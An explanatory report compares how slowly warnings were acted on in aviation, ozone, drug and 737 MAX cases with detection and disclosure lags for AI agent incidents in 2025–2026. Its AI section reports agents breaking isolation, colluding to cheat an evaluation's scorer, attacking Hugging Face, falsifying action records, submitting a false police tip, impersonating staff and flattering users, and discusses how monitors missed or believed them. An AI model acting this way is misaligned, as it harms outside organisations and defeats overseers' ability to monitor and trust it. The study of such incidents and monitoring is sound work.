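On 1 December 1974, a TWA Boeing 727 descending through cloud towards Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain about 25 nautical miles short of the runway. All 92 people on board died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, found that pilots and controllers had understood the same instruction differently. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), a controller cleared the crew for the approach when they were still 44 miles from the airport. The captain took this to mean he could descend at once to 1,800 feet, although that altitude was safe only on a later part of the route. The controller expected the pilots to avoid high ground themselves.

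About six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the way to the same runway. They descended to 1,800 feet about 25 miles out, landed normally and realised the error only when they reviewed the chart afterwards. They reported the near miss because their airline had started an anonymous safety programme that January and had promised not to punish anyone for what it learned.

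After receiving the report, the airline contacted the control tower at Dulles, and its representative came away believing that controllers would issue the clearance closer to the airport and watch flights on radar when they had time. The airline also showed the chart to several of its own pilots, who all read it correctly. It concluded that it didn't need to recommend anything to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran air traffic control. It warned its own crews in a notice, which TWA's pilots did not receive, that the words "cleared for approach" generally put them on their own and that they should check every minimum altitude before descending.

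The October flight was part of a wider problem that others already knew about, but from inside one airline it could reasonably have looked like a single crew's error. The US Air Force and TWA had both told the FAA that pilots could misinterpret the phrase, and NTSB found that military and civil aviation officials had been worried about it for several years. FAA witnesses nevertheless testified that they had not known of any potential misunderstanding. The FAA had therefore been warned of the general danger, but had not received the evidence that it had just nearly destroyed an airliner at a particular runway.

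The FAA had no formal system through which pilots or controllers could report unsafe procedures near airports. Witnesses told the NTSB that people kept quiet because they feared punishment. About half an hour before the crash, a different crew had doubted a similar clearance, asked the controller for the minimum safe altitude and landed without trouble, but there was no routine way to use their question to warn the next flight.

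To help Flight 514, a reporting system would have had to record the airport, the runway, the wording of the clearance, and the aircraft's distance and altitude. Someone would then have had to tell every airline within six weeks. The NTSB judged that open reporting and investigation of the October flight "might have resulted" in such a warning. The warning could plausibly have worked, because the captain had doubts. He noticed a minimum of 3,400 feet for a nearby part of the route and decided that it did not apply to him, a question that a notice about this exact approach would have answered.

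Radar could also have revealed the problem. The equipment at Dulles could already show controllers the altitude of suitably equipped aircraft, and the NTSB criticised the FAA for not using it to keep descending flights clear of the ground. An automatic comparison between altitude and terrain could have flagged the October descent even if its crew had never reported it. Having a controller watch the screen was not enough to save Flight 514. The controller saw a reading of 2,000 feet and tried to call the crew, but the plane had already crashed.

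The FAA launched a reporting programme in May 1975, the forerunner of today's Aviation Safety Reporting System, and took steps to install altitude warnings on controllers' radar. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, also credits the accident with helping to bring ground-proximity alarms into cockpits.

### The Antarctic ozone hole: the readings looked like errors

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone layer above their station at Halley Bay had thinned dramatically each spring. NASA had been measuring ozone by satellite since the 1970s but had not announced the thinning first. According to the popular explanation, which Lawrence Hall of Science's *OZ6. The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85* teaches to students, NASA's scientists had programmed their computer to ignore readings outside the expected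 range and discovered the low values only when they went back to the data after Farman's team had published.

That explanation is partly right. Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units, each equivalent to a layer of pure ozone a hundredth of a millimetre thick. NASA's software estimated ozone by comparing the satellite's measurements with 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, covering 200 to 650 units. It could not reliably interpret readings far below that range, so it flagged them as suspect. *What did NASA know?* (Gavin, 2017) puts the cut-off at 180 units. But the software kept the readings, and NASA's scientists say they noticed the flags almost immediately. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018), by two scientists who worked at the NASA centre that processed the data, gives the following sequence.

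| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 1983 | Shanklin writes to a NASA office in Virginia about readings of around 200 units at Halley Bay and asks whether satellites can confirm them |
| November 1983 | The office replies that it has forwarded the letter to a colleague; no record shows that it reached the satellite team in Maryland |
| June 1984 | The satellite team processes the data for October 1983 and finds very low values over Antarctica, but ground readings from the South Pole are about twice as high |
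| October 1984 | New readings from the South Pole agree with the satellite |
| December 1984 | The team submits a summary of its findings to a conference |
| May 1985 | Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin publish |
| August 1985 | The NASA team shows its first map of the hole at the conference in Prague |

In June 1984, the team first suspected a faulty instrument, which was sensible because the satellite had been designed to last one year and had been in orbit for more than five. The team then checked readings from the South Pole station, which it had long trusted. Those readings were wrong, probably because of an operator error, and the station's scientists later retracted them. Halley Bay's readings would have settled the matter, but the British had not sent them to the international archive that NASA used. A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, had also reported low ozone at a conference in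 1984, but his report attracted little notice.

Bhartia and McPeters have NASA's reputation to defend, and Farman's account was more critical. In an interview that a reader quotes beneath Gavin's article, he complained that the software had flagged about 70% of October's data and nobody had looked at it, because NASA would not pay one person to examine it. The team's conference summary of December 1984 supports NASA on the central point because it was written five months before Farman's paper appeared, and Farman himself accepted that NASA had known before May. Gavin concludes that the delay came mostly from poor communication between separate groups rather than blind trust in software.

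An alarm on the share of rejected readings would have worked without anyone predicting an ozone hole, as long as it recorded how many readings the software rejected, where and in which month. A worn-out sensor is unlikely to cause a sudden cluster of rejections over one continent in one season while readings elsewhere stay normal. But the alarm alone would have saved little time. NASA was processing its data about nine months late, and after the team saw the flags, it spent further months trying to reconcile them with the false readings from the South Pole. Faster processing and access to more than one ground station mattered as much as the alarm. With both, the two groups might have confirmed the hole around the end of 1983, when NASA already had Shanklin's letter.

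Scientists' expectations also affected which readings they trusted. Before the discovery, they thought industrial chemicals would reduce total ozone by only about 1% per decade, with the first effects appearing some 40 kilometres up. A huge seasonal loss over Antarctica did not fit those predictions. The delay may have done little harm. Gavin thinks another group would soon have found the hole anyway, with much the same effect on the talks that led to the 1987 Montreal Protocol, the treaty restricting the chemicals.

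### Vioxx: the harm looked like a common illness

Merck launched the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in May 1999, mainly for arthritis, and withdrew it in September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that over 80 million people took it in those five years. Doctors could already report suspected side effects through the kind of scheme set up after thalidomide. These schemes missed the danger because heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so when a patient had one, the doctor had no particular reason to blame a painkiller.

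Early evidence of Vioxx's danger came from a trial in which Merck compared it with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 patients. Merck sent the results to the FDA in June 2000. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, report that 0.5% of the Vioxx patients had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen. At those rates, a doctor with 50 patients on Vioxx would expect 0.2 extra heart attacks over the length of the trial, which is too few for the doctor to notice.

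The trial compared Vioxx with naproxen rather than a placebo, so its results could mean either that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them, as aspirin does. The investigators favoured the second explanation. According to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, an FDA advisory committee took almost two years to hold its first meeting on the danger. The drug's label gained a warning in April 2002, but sales continued. In September 2004, a placebo-controlled trial settled the question by finding more heart attacks and strokes among people who had taken Vioxx for over 18 months. Merck withdrew the drug that month.

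Earlier trials also included few of the people most at risk. *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data* finds that the trials' designs sharply limited the number of participants with heart disease, whereas 68.8% of older patients taking arthritis medicines in Western Australia in 2000 also took medicines for heart and circulatory disease. Merck's conduct made matters worse. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* says that a published report of another Vioxx trial left out some participants' deaths.

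Patadia and colleagues compared how early two kinds of surveillance could have detected the heart attack risk from Vioxx. In WHO's database of voluntary reports, the first report linking the drug to a heart attack arrived only in late 2003, and the link became strong enough to count as a signal in the last quarter of 2004, after the withdrawal. About 93% of the 2,422 such reports the database eventually held concerned heart attacks that had happened before the withdrawal, but doctors, patients and companies sent them in only once the danger was public. In electronic health records covering 30 million people in four European countries, the signal was already strong in the third quarter of 2000, when patients on Vioxx appeared to have 4.5 times the usual risk.

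The true increase was probably smaller, because the method did not correct for other differences between people who took Vioxx and people who did not, and arthritis is associated with heart disease. The apparent risk fell to about double over the next two years, close to the 1.9-fold increase in the placebo trial. Patadia and colleagues also note that researchers can wait six months to a year for access to new records.

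Moslemzadeh and colleagues tried to remove such differences using British patient records. They looked at people who had suffered a heart attack, stroke or heart failure and asked whether each person was more likely to have been taking Vioxx in the three months beforehand than in earlier periods. This method compares each patient with themselves, so fixed traits such as sex or inherited risk cancel out. It made the danger statistically detectable after Vioxx had been on the market for two years. The more conventional method, which compares patients who had these events with similar patients who did not, took three years.

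Comparing patients with their own past exaggerates a drug's risk when the drug is becoming more popular, because people are more likely to be taking it this month than last year even if it is harmless. Vioxx was gaining users in those first two years. A Danish study that Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite used a related design with a comparison group, which can correct for such trends, and found the signal after 18 months. So the general result does not seem to depend on this flaw.

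All these studies looked for heart problems because we now know that Vioxx caused them. In 1999 a monitor would have had to follow every new drug and a list of serious illnesses, including common ones, which would have produced false alarms. If 1,000 harmless drugs were each compared with 20 illnesses using a test with a 5% false-positive rate, about 1,000 of the 20,000 comparisons would wrongly suggest a danger. But by mid-2000 regulators could have searched specifically for heart attacks, because the naproxen trial had already pointed to them. With records of what each patient took, when, and what illnesses followed, they could have compared Vioxx users with people who took neither painkiller. That would have tested the theory that naproxen protected against heart attacks, four years before the placebo trial did. The FDA began building Sentinel, a system for such searches, in 2008.

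### Boeing 737 MAX: the response was too weak

On 29 October 2018, a nearly new Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down, and the pilots could not regain control. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. The FAA and Boeing quickly recognized the danger. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive on how crews should respond to the fault, and Boeing began work on a redesign.

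On 3 December 2018, the FAA estimated that, even with the directive in force, MCAS could cause more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths if nobody fixed it, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. The estimate assumed a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft flying over 30 years. The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019 and allowed the aircraft to fly in the meantime. On 10 March 2019, a second 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed after a similar failure, bringing the death toll from both crashes to 346, as FlightGlobal reports. Only then did the FAA ground the model.

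The decision is easier to understand when the risk is considered only for the seven months from December to the planned fix in July. Fifteen crashes in 30 years is an average of one every two years. At that rate, the chance of a crash in those seven months would have been about one in four even if all 4,800 aircraft had already been flying. Only a few hundred were in service, so the implied risk was far lower. Aerospace America reports that FAA head Steve Dickson later told Congress that the agency had believed the directive was enough.

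But the estimate depended on the FAA's guess that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly when MCAS activated by mistake. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* quotes an engineer who had produced an equivalent figure for a different analysis. He had asked several FAA pilots, received wildly different answers and settled on one in 100 as reasonable. He said another choice could have changed the result significantly, and a 2022 National Academies review acknowledged this. If one pilot in ten fails rather than one in 100, the predicted number of crashes is ten times higher.

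Evidence against the assumption already existed. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator, a delay he described as catastrophic. FAA guidance assumes that pilots will recognise and react to such a problem in four seconds. Boeing mentioned the result in at least six internal documents but could find no record of sharing it with the FAA. MCAS was also known to have failed twice in service, on the Lion Air flight that crashed and on the same aircraft the day before, when another crew regained control. If pilots failed to regain control only once in 100 times, the chance of at least one crash in two failures was about 2%.

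Two events are too few to give a reliable rate, and crashes attract more attention than successful recoveries, so other crews may have dealt with the same fault without anyone hearing about it. A monitor could have checked by searching flight recorders across the fleet for every activation of MCAS on a bad sensor reading, and noting how long each crew took to respond and whether they recovered. The total number of activations was needed to estimate how often they led to a crash. With so few aircraft in service, the search might still have found only a handful of events, but the simulator result would have given the FAA a reason to repeat the test with ordinary airline pilots instead of relying on a guess.

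Better measurements would not necessarily have changed the FAA's decision. In February 2019 the agency's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, told members of Congress that the Lion Air crash was a "one off" and blamed it on the pilots. He later said that what the agency had learned about MCAS had raised no serious red flags for him, because Boeing had designed the cockpit on the assumption that pilots would intervene. To affect a decision made on that basis, monitoring would have needed a rule for when to act. For example, the FAA could have agreed in advance to ground any aircraft model after a fatal crash until someone had tested the assumptions its safety depended on. Such a rule would also ground some safe aircraft, which is expensive for airlines and inconvenient for passengers. But officials wouldn't have to choose a threshold while a manufacturer was promising a fix within weeks.

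### Which remedies depend on knowing the failure mode?

Most of these cases involved more than one kind of failure. Shanklin's letter about ozone was lost inside NASA, the October warning stayed inside one airline, and Boeing kept its simulator result from the FAA. NASA's scientists also saw odd numbers and explained them as harmless, as did Merck's investigators. Fixing only one step can therefore move the delay to the next. A reporting scheme would not have warned TWA's pilots if no one had been free to investigate the reports, and even a correct diagnosis of the cause can lead to too little action, as it did with the 737 MAX.

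The monitors that might have helped didn't require anyone to predict the particular failure, but someone had to decide in advance what to count. People can set up a birth register because they think malformations matter, without any theory about sedatives, and an engineer who knows that aircraft shouldn't fly into hills can design an altitude alarm without knowing the phrase that sent them there. Designers can often name the harm, or the kind of reading that should look normal, long before they can name the cause. The exception below is the search for MCAS activations, which became possible only once investigators understood the first crash.

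| Failure point | Case | Remedy | Did the remedy require knowing the failure mode in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody collected reports | Thalidomide | A register of births with each type of malformation and the mother's medicines; a reporting scheme for doctors | No, but someone had to choose birth defects as a harm to count |
| The warning stayed inside one organisation | TWA Flight 514 | Protected reports that reach every airline; automatic altitude alarms | No for the reports; the alarms required knowing the harm but not its cause |
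| Scientists set the readings aside as probable errors | Antarctic ozone hole | A count of rejected readings by place and month; prompt checks against several ground stations | No |
| The harm looked like a common illness | Vioxx | Routine comparison of illness rates in people who do and do not take a drug | No, but common illnesses such as heart attacks had to be on the list |
| The response was too weak | Boeing 737 MAX | A grounding rule agreed in advance; a search of flight data for every mistaken MCAS activation | No for the rule; yes for the search |

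## How quickly were the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 found, and by whom?

Most of the AI incidents that became public in 2026 happened while developers or outside evaluators were training or testing agents. Developers keep detailed records of this work, often including the agent's written reasoning before each step, so in principle they could have found many incidents within hours. Where the dates are at least roughly known, incidents typically became public about three months after they started.

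### Dates and delays

The table lists ten episodes from 2026 in order of onset. Where a date is known only to the month, the disclosure lag is a range. A dash means the date or finder is unclear.

| Episode | Onset | Recognition | Notification | Publication | Finder | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude enters an outside system during a test | January | August or early September | – | Early September | Anthropic, in a second log review | 7–8 months |
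| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | First case in April | By 30 July | – | 30 July | Anthropic, in a log review | 91–120 days for the first case |
| OpenAI agents post messages on a German wiki | May (estimated) | – | – | 4 September | Outside researchers, possibly after OpenAI staff | About 101–115 days |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | – | – | September | – | About 4 months |
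| Agents submit visa forms to the US State Department | May and August | – | – | October | – | 4–6 months; 1–3 months |
| An OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 10 September | 10 September | 23 September | – | 97 days |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11 July | By 16 July (Hugging Face); 20 July (OpenAI) | 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) | Hugging Face | 5 or 10 days |
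| Agents take unauthorised actions in UK government tests | July | By 4 August | Before 4 August | 4 August | UK AI Security Institute | 4–34 days |
| Claude sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | Anthropic | 83 days |
| Agents probe Epoch AI's website | October | – | – | Autumn | – | – |

The visa forms supply two disclosure lags, so the table has ten. With the Hugging Face attack counted as ten days, the median lag is between 92 and 106 days, depending on the exact dates. The sample is small and made up of episodes that attracted attention, so the median is a rough guide to well-known cases and weak evidence about agent failures in general.

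Only the Philadelphia case has a known date for every step. Claude Haiku 4.5 was practising tasks on randomly selected web pages when it filled in a police form for tips about unsolved murders, falsely claiming to remember someone near the scene. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic found the submission 72 days later and told the police nine days after that. The police called the delay "unacceptable", but Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that their system had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

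Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or buy anything, but those instructions did not forbid submitting forms. A monitor that checked the model's actions against its instructions could have let the false tip through, even though any person reading it would have seen the problem.

OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare incident 84 days after its agent had entered the portal, and Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 23 September. It is unclear when OpenAI recognised the incident, so the 84 days could reflect slow detection, slow notification or both. The TechRadar opinion piece lists the 84 days alongside Philadelphia's 72, but the 72 days end when the developer noticed. The closer comparison is the 81 days before Philadelphia's police learned of their incident.

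Even less is known about the Gemini and State Department episodes. TechRadar reports that Google took roughly four months to confirm that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. The episode involving State Department visa forms may be the one Anthropic disclosed on 9 October. Fortune reports that in the Anthropic case, a model submitted forms to a government website that the company did not name.

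### Four warnings before OpenAI made the connection

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, has one of the shortest disclosure lags in the table. It is also the best-documented case of people seeing warnings but not understanding them.

In an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of these agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored so that they could cheat on it.

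In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the attack and the weeks before it. The following signals reached someone at the company.

| Date | Signal | Response | Days before the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | Agents remain able to do both in later runs | 46 |
| 27 June | A security tool flags unusual network activity | Responders trace it to the evaluation and the agents' messages; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop | 14 |
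| 5 July | An alert follows the failure of a shared internal service | Responders find that agents had taken control of the service, shut it down and restrict access; evaluations resume on 7 July | 6 |
| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual account activity | OpenAI stops the evaluation and connects its agents to the attack the next day | 8 days after it began |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, and announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. It realised that its own agents were probably the attackers only on 20 July, when investigators found login details that Hugging Face had already replaced after the intrusion.

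The detection lag depends heavily on what counts as the start of the incident. OpenAI recognised its part in the attack nine days after the breach on 11 July, 55 days after agents first reached the internet through an internal service on 26 May, and 69 days after the agents first messaged one another on 12 May. But if the incident was the unauthorised use of the internet, the lag was close to zero, because an internal team recognised it at about the time it started. *The Indian Express* article *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* says that the agents went on for two months without anyone realising what they were doing, although at least one team knew part of it.

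### Why OpenAI's monitoring missed the attack

OpenAI gives several reasons. It ran these agents without the safeguards it puts on its products because it wanted to measure their full abilities. It monitored the written reasoning of some models, but mainly the coding agents used by its own staff rather than research runs. The behaviour also didn't fit neatly into its existing categories of safety or security incident. Responders identified on 27 June that the agents had set up a way to communicate, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about it or why it mattered.

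The response on 5 July fits this last explanation. Staff found a compromised internal service, restricted access to it and reported the flaw to its maker, as they might have done after an ordinary attack. They then restarted the evaluations. But the attackers were OpenAI's own agents, so repairing the service did not remove the source of the attack. Some of the models had been trained while agents could still exchange messages and reach the internet, and on 8 July, agents found another way to do both.

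OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This claim calls for caution because the company improved its detection methods after studying this incident, so success here does not show how well they would catch a different one. A day's notice is also less than the company already had. Responders had traced the agents' activity two weeks before the breach, and the obstacle during that time was the decision to let the run continue.

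In June, OpenAI's on-call staff could let the evaluation continue while its significance was uncertain. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This will interrupt some harmless research, but a paused evaluation can usually be restarted.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the week of the attack. They did not assess the company's response, which was outside the agreed scope of their work. They found that many agents wrote in their reasoning that what they were doing was out of bounds and unethical, and then did it anyway. Anyone reading that reasoning as the agents produced it would have had far clearer evidence than unusual network traffic.

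The records were not perfectly reliable, though. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified part of the record of their actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts examined, always on a small scale. In the cases they saw, the falsification was aimed at the automated scorer rather than human overseers, but a monitor that relies on the same record could also be misled. Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told The Indian Express that the AI models his team used to analyse the transcripts were "very credulous" and often accepted the rogue agents' reasoning. Human researchers could correct for this afterwards, but an automated monitor working alone during the attack might have accepted the agents' justifications and raised no alarm.

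Staff cannot always stop a problem quickly once they have recognised it. Fladgate describes another incident, on 20 September, in which an automated shutdown failed and a model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

### Who noticed first

In several cases the developer discovered the incident by going back through old records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three breaches of outside organisations that the company found while reviewing transcripts of its tests. The post came nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack and refers to that disclosure, which probably prompted the review. If so, Anthropic took at most nine days to find and describe incidents that had gone unnoticed for up to three months, and for most of that time nobody was looking for this kind of failure.

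SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic's first review covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a fourth breach, dating from January, because it left out a separate batch. Anthropic came across that batch in August while gathering records METR had requested for its investigation, then scanned it and found the breach.

The affected organisations were seldom able to raise the alarm themselves. Hugging Face was an exception. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, by the security think tank IST, notes that the company relied substantially on its own AI-based defences for detection. Few police departments or statistics agencies have similar defences. Philadelphia's spam filter kept the false tip from detectives, which prevented harm but also meant that nobody asked who had sent it.

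The same thing happened on the German wiki. Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used the little-visited site to share answers to a research task, leaving about 18,000 posts. Moderators deleted some of them, as they might any other spam. The agents' origin became public only after outsiders studied the site's edit history and published collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on 4 September. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that OpenAI then confirmed the incident. The researchers' best guess is that OpenAI staff had found out earlier, because activity on the site fell sharply, probably after the company intervened. If they are right, the detection lag may have been fairly short, with most of the delay falling between detection and public disclosure. The start date is also an estimate. The researchers' timeline places the agents' first successful post between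 12 May, when OpenAI says they began communicating inside the company, and 26 May, when they reached the internet through the internal service.

Evaluators can find incidents quickly when they study the results of their own tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge in July. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that AISI identified 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in ten of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. The project's maintainer rejected the code, and investigators found no resulting harm. AISI published its findings on 4 August. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* adds that AISI notified GitHub, which hosted the project,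 before publishing and worked with it to alert affected users.

The rate of ten runs in 122, about 8%, does not measure how often AI products fail in ordinary use, because AISI had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to test the limits of what the agents could do. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model in the incident was Claude Mythos 5, so a government tester told the public about that failure before the model's developer did.

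Outside testing can also harm third parties. In October, agents in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether AI systems behave as their developers intend, probed the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI describes three such events involving the company Trajectory Labs in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, and says that the agents accessed no private data. Its account gives the target's side of the episode, which is missing from most of the other cases.

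### Faster detection in 2025

Two incidents from 2025 show that detection can work much faster, at least for certain kinds of failure.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. The company's own monitoring had detected suspicious activity about two months earlier, in mid-September. Over the next ten days, the company investigated, banned accounts and notified affected organisations where it judged this appropriate. The campaign's start date is unclear, so the detection lag is unknown, but the attackers were still active when Anthropic found the campaign.

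People directed that campaign, so it was not a control incident. Developers expect criminals and spies to misuse their products, and have staff and software watching customer accounts for it. In the 2026 tests, the developer or its contractor had asked the models to carry out cyberattacks as part of an exercise, so a monitor that looked only for hacking would have raised an alarm on nearly every run. A useful monitor would have had to detect when the target was real, which depended on facts outside the conversation. TechRadar reports that in Anthropic's cases the models had been told they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with the evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet. The transcript of an attack on a real company could therefore look like a successful test.

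In the other case, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025 and made it sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their ideas even when these were foolish or harmful. Researchers had been publishing measurements of sycophancy in language models since 2022, and OpenAI had discussed the risk internally. But according to the company's review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the evaluations it used to decide whether to release an update included no specific test for sycophancy.

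The tests OpenAI did run produced good results, and a small trial suggested users liked the new version, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and released the update on 24 and 25 April. Users complained within days. By Sunday 27 April the company had concluded something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

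The problem was detected about three days after release. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT, the change reached them almost at once, and anyone could recognise absurd flattery and post a screenshot of it. In Philadelphia, only one form went to one department, so none of these advantages applied. A gradual increase in flattery over a year would also have been harder to notice, because users would have had no sudden change to complain about.

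In the GPT-4o case, the first signal came from expert testers before release, but OpenAI acted only after the public had supplied much more evidence of the same kind. In its review, the company said it would treat problems such as sycophancy as reasons to block a release, even on the basis of qualitative judgements. That makes a sycophancy test more likely to stop the next sycophantic model, but catching a different problem would still depend on someone taking a vague impression seriously.

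### What the Manifold ledger adds

The largest collection of dates comes from Manifold Security's ledger of publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that, as of 30 October, the ledger held 59 incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. Manifold sells security for AI systems and has a commercial interest in making agents look dangerous, so another group should check its choice of cases.

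Seventy days is shorter than the median of roughly 100 days for the episodes in the table. The table is weighted towards breaches of governments and companies, which may take longer to investigate and clear for publication, but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance. Mandiant's 14-day median for computer intrusions in 2025 measures only the time to detection, so it isn't comparable with either figure.

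Part of the wait between detection and publication can be justified. A company may need to repair a flaw, confirm which organisations were affected and tell them privately before it publishes. Hal Lonas, the technology chief of the identity-verification company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days was far too long, but he accepted that the right interval depends on the type of incident and how long a repair takes. When several companies are involved, the slowest can hold up the others. Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for developers, says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it timed the post so that it and some of the other parties could complete their disclosures.

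The published accounts also lack detail. Manifold found that only 24% of them fully disclosed the root cause and only 12% gave the exact model and version. Without the version, another company cannot easily tell whether it is running the same agent. Prompt disclosure would therefore help less than it appears to, because a notice that omits the cause gives other companies little to search for in their own records.

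Other counts differ widely. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had documented 44 incidents, including agents that faked results and agents that broke out of tests. The co-founder of Mitiga who wrote for TechRadar counted about 30 accounts published by four developers between July and October, and put the real number at more than 80. The totals differ partly because the unit of counting varies. AISI's tests, for example, could be counted as one disclosure, ten runs or 19 actions.

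### Incidents that nobody has found yet

Like the list of withdrawn drugs, the table includes only cases whose delay had ended by the day of the count. Statisticians call this right truncation, and it makes the observed delays understate the true ones.

Suppose one incident begins every day, and half of all incidents are found after 30 days and the other half after 300. After 100 days, 100 incidents have begun, but only about 35 are known, all of them quickly found incidents that began in the first 70 days. Someone compiling a list of known incidents that day would calculate an average lag of 30 days, although the true average is 165, and would see no sign in the data that most incidents were missing.

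Manifold's ledger has the same problem. It is dated 30 October, so it can include an incident that began on 1 September only if the incident was disclosed within 59 days. Every September incident in the ledger therefore has a lag below the 70-day median, however slowly companies disclose them. The bias is worse when incidents are becoming more common, because a larger share of them is recent.

Anthropic's fourth breach shows how much one late discovery can change the known disclosure lags. By the beginning of August, the company had disclosed three breaches, the oldest about three or four months old at publication. A month later it disclosed a fourth, which had happened before the other three and had a lag of seven to eight months. It was missing from the earlier count only because nobody had found it. More late discoveries may follow. Axios, as cited by Fladgate, reported in September that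 OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had acted outside the bounds that independent evaluators considered acceptable. Many of these may prove trivial, but few have published dates.

Grouping incidents by the month they began and waiting before calculating a median can reduce the bias. A fair median for January 2026 might not be available until well into 2027. Epidemiologists who need an answer sooner use the delays in older cases to estimate how many recent cases are still missing from the data. That works when detection methods stay much the same, but in July 2026 at least one major developer began searching old transcripts for a kind of failure it had not looked for before.

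Such searches can also make detection appear to get worse. A company that reviews a year of records may publish several old incidents at once, all with long lags, which can raise that month's median lag. A developer that never searches its archives can keep its median low, so a low median means little unless the company also says how many records it examined.

Some incidents will never enter the data because the logs will have been deleted. TechRadar calls 90-day log retention typical. With that limit, the Philadelphia police would have had nine days left to examine their records from the day of the false tip when Anthropic notified them, and the Australian government would have had six. A company that learned of an intrusion after four months would have had no logs left from the day it happened.

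## What can monitoring pick up before anyone has defined the failure?

Nobody can search deleted logs, so whoever sets up monitoring has to decide what to keep and what to count before knowing what will go wrong. How much they need to know in advance depends on where the warning comes from.

| Source of signal | What someone must know in advance | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests with warning thresholds | The dangerous skill, and the score that should cause concern | Skills nobody tests; how a model tends to behave in ordinary use |
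| Near-miss counts | The limit that should hold | Failures where nobody set a limit |
| Automated review of agent logs | What a bad action looks like, or what normal activity looks like | Actions that are harmful only because of facts outside the log |
| User complaints | Nothing about the failure, but users need somewhere to complain | Harm that users don't notice, don't blame on the system or don't report |
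| Reports from affected outsiders | Nothing about the failure, but outsiders need to know whom to tell | Damage that nobody connects with an AI system |
| Public databases | A broad definition of an incident | Incidents that never reach the press or the database's contributors |

### Capability tests and rare failures

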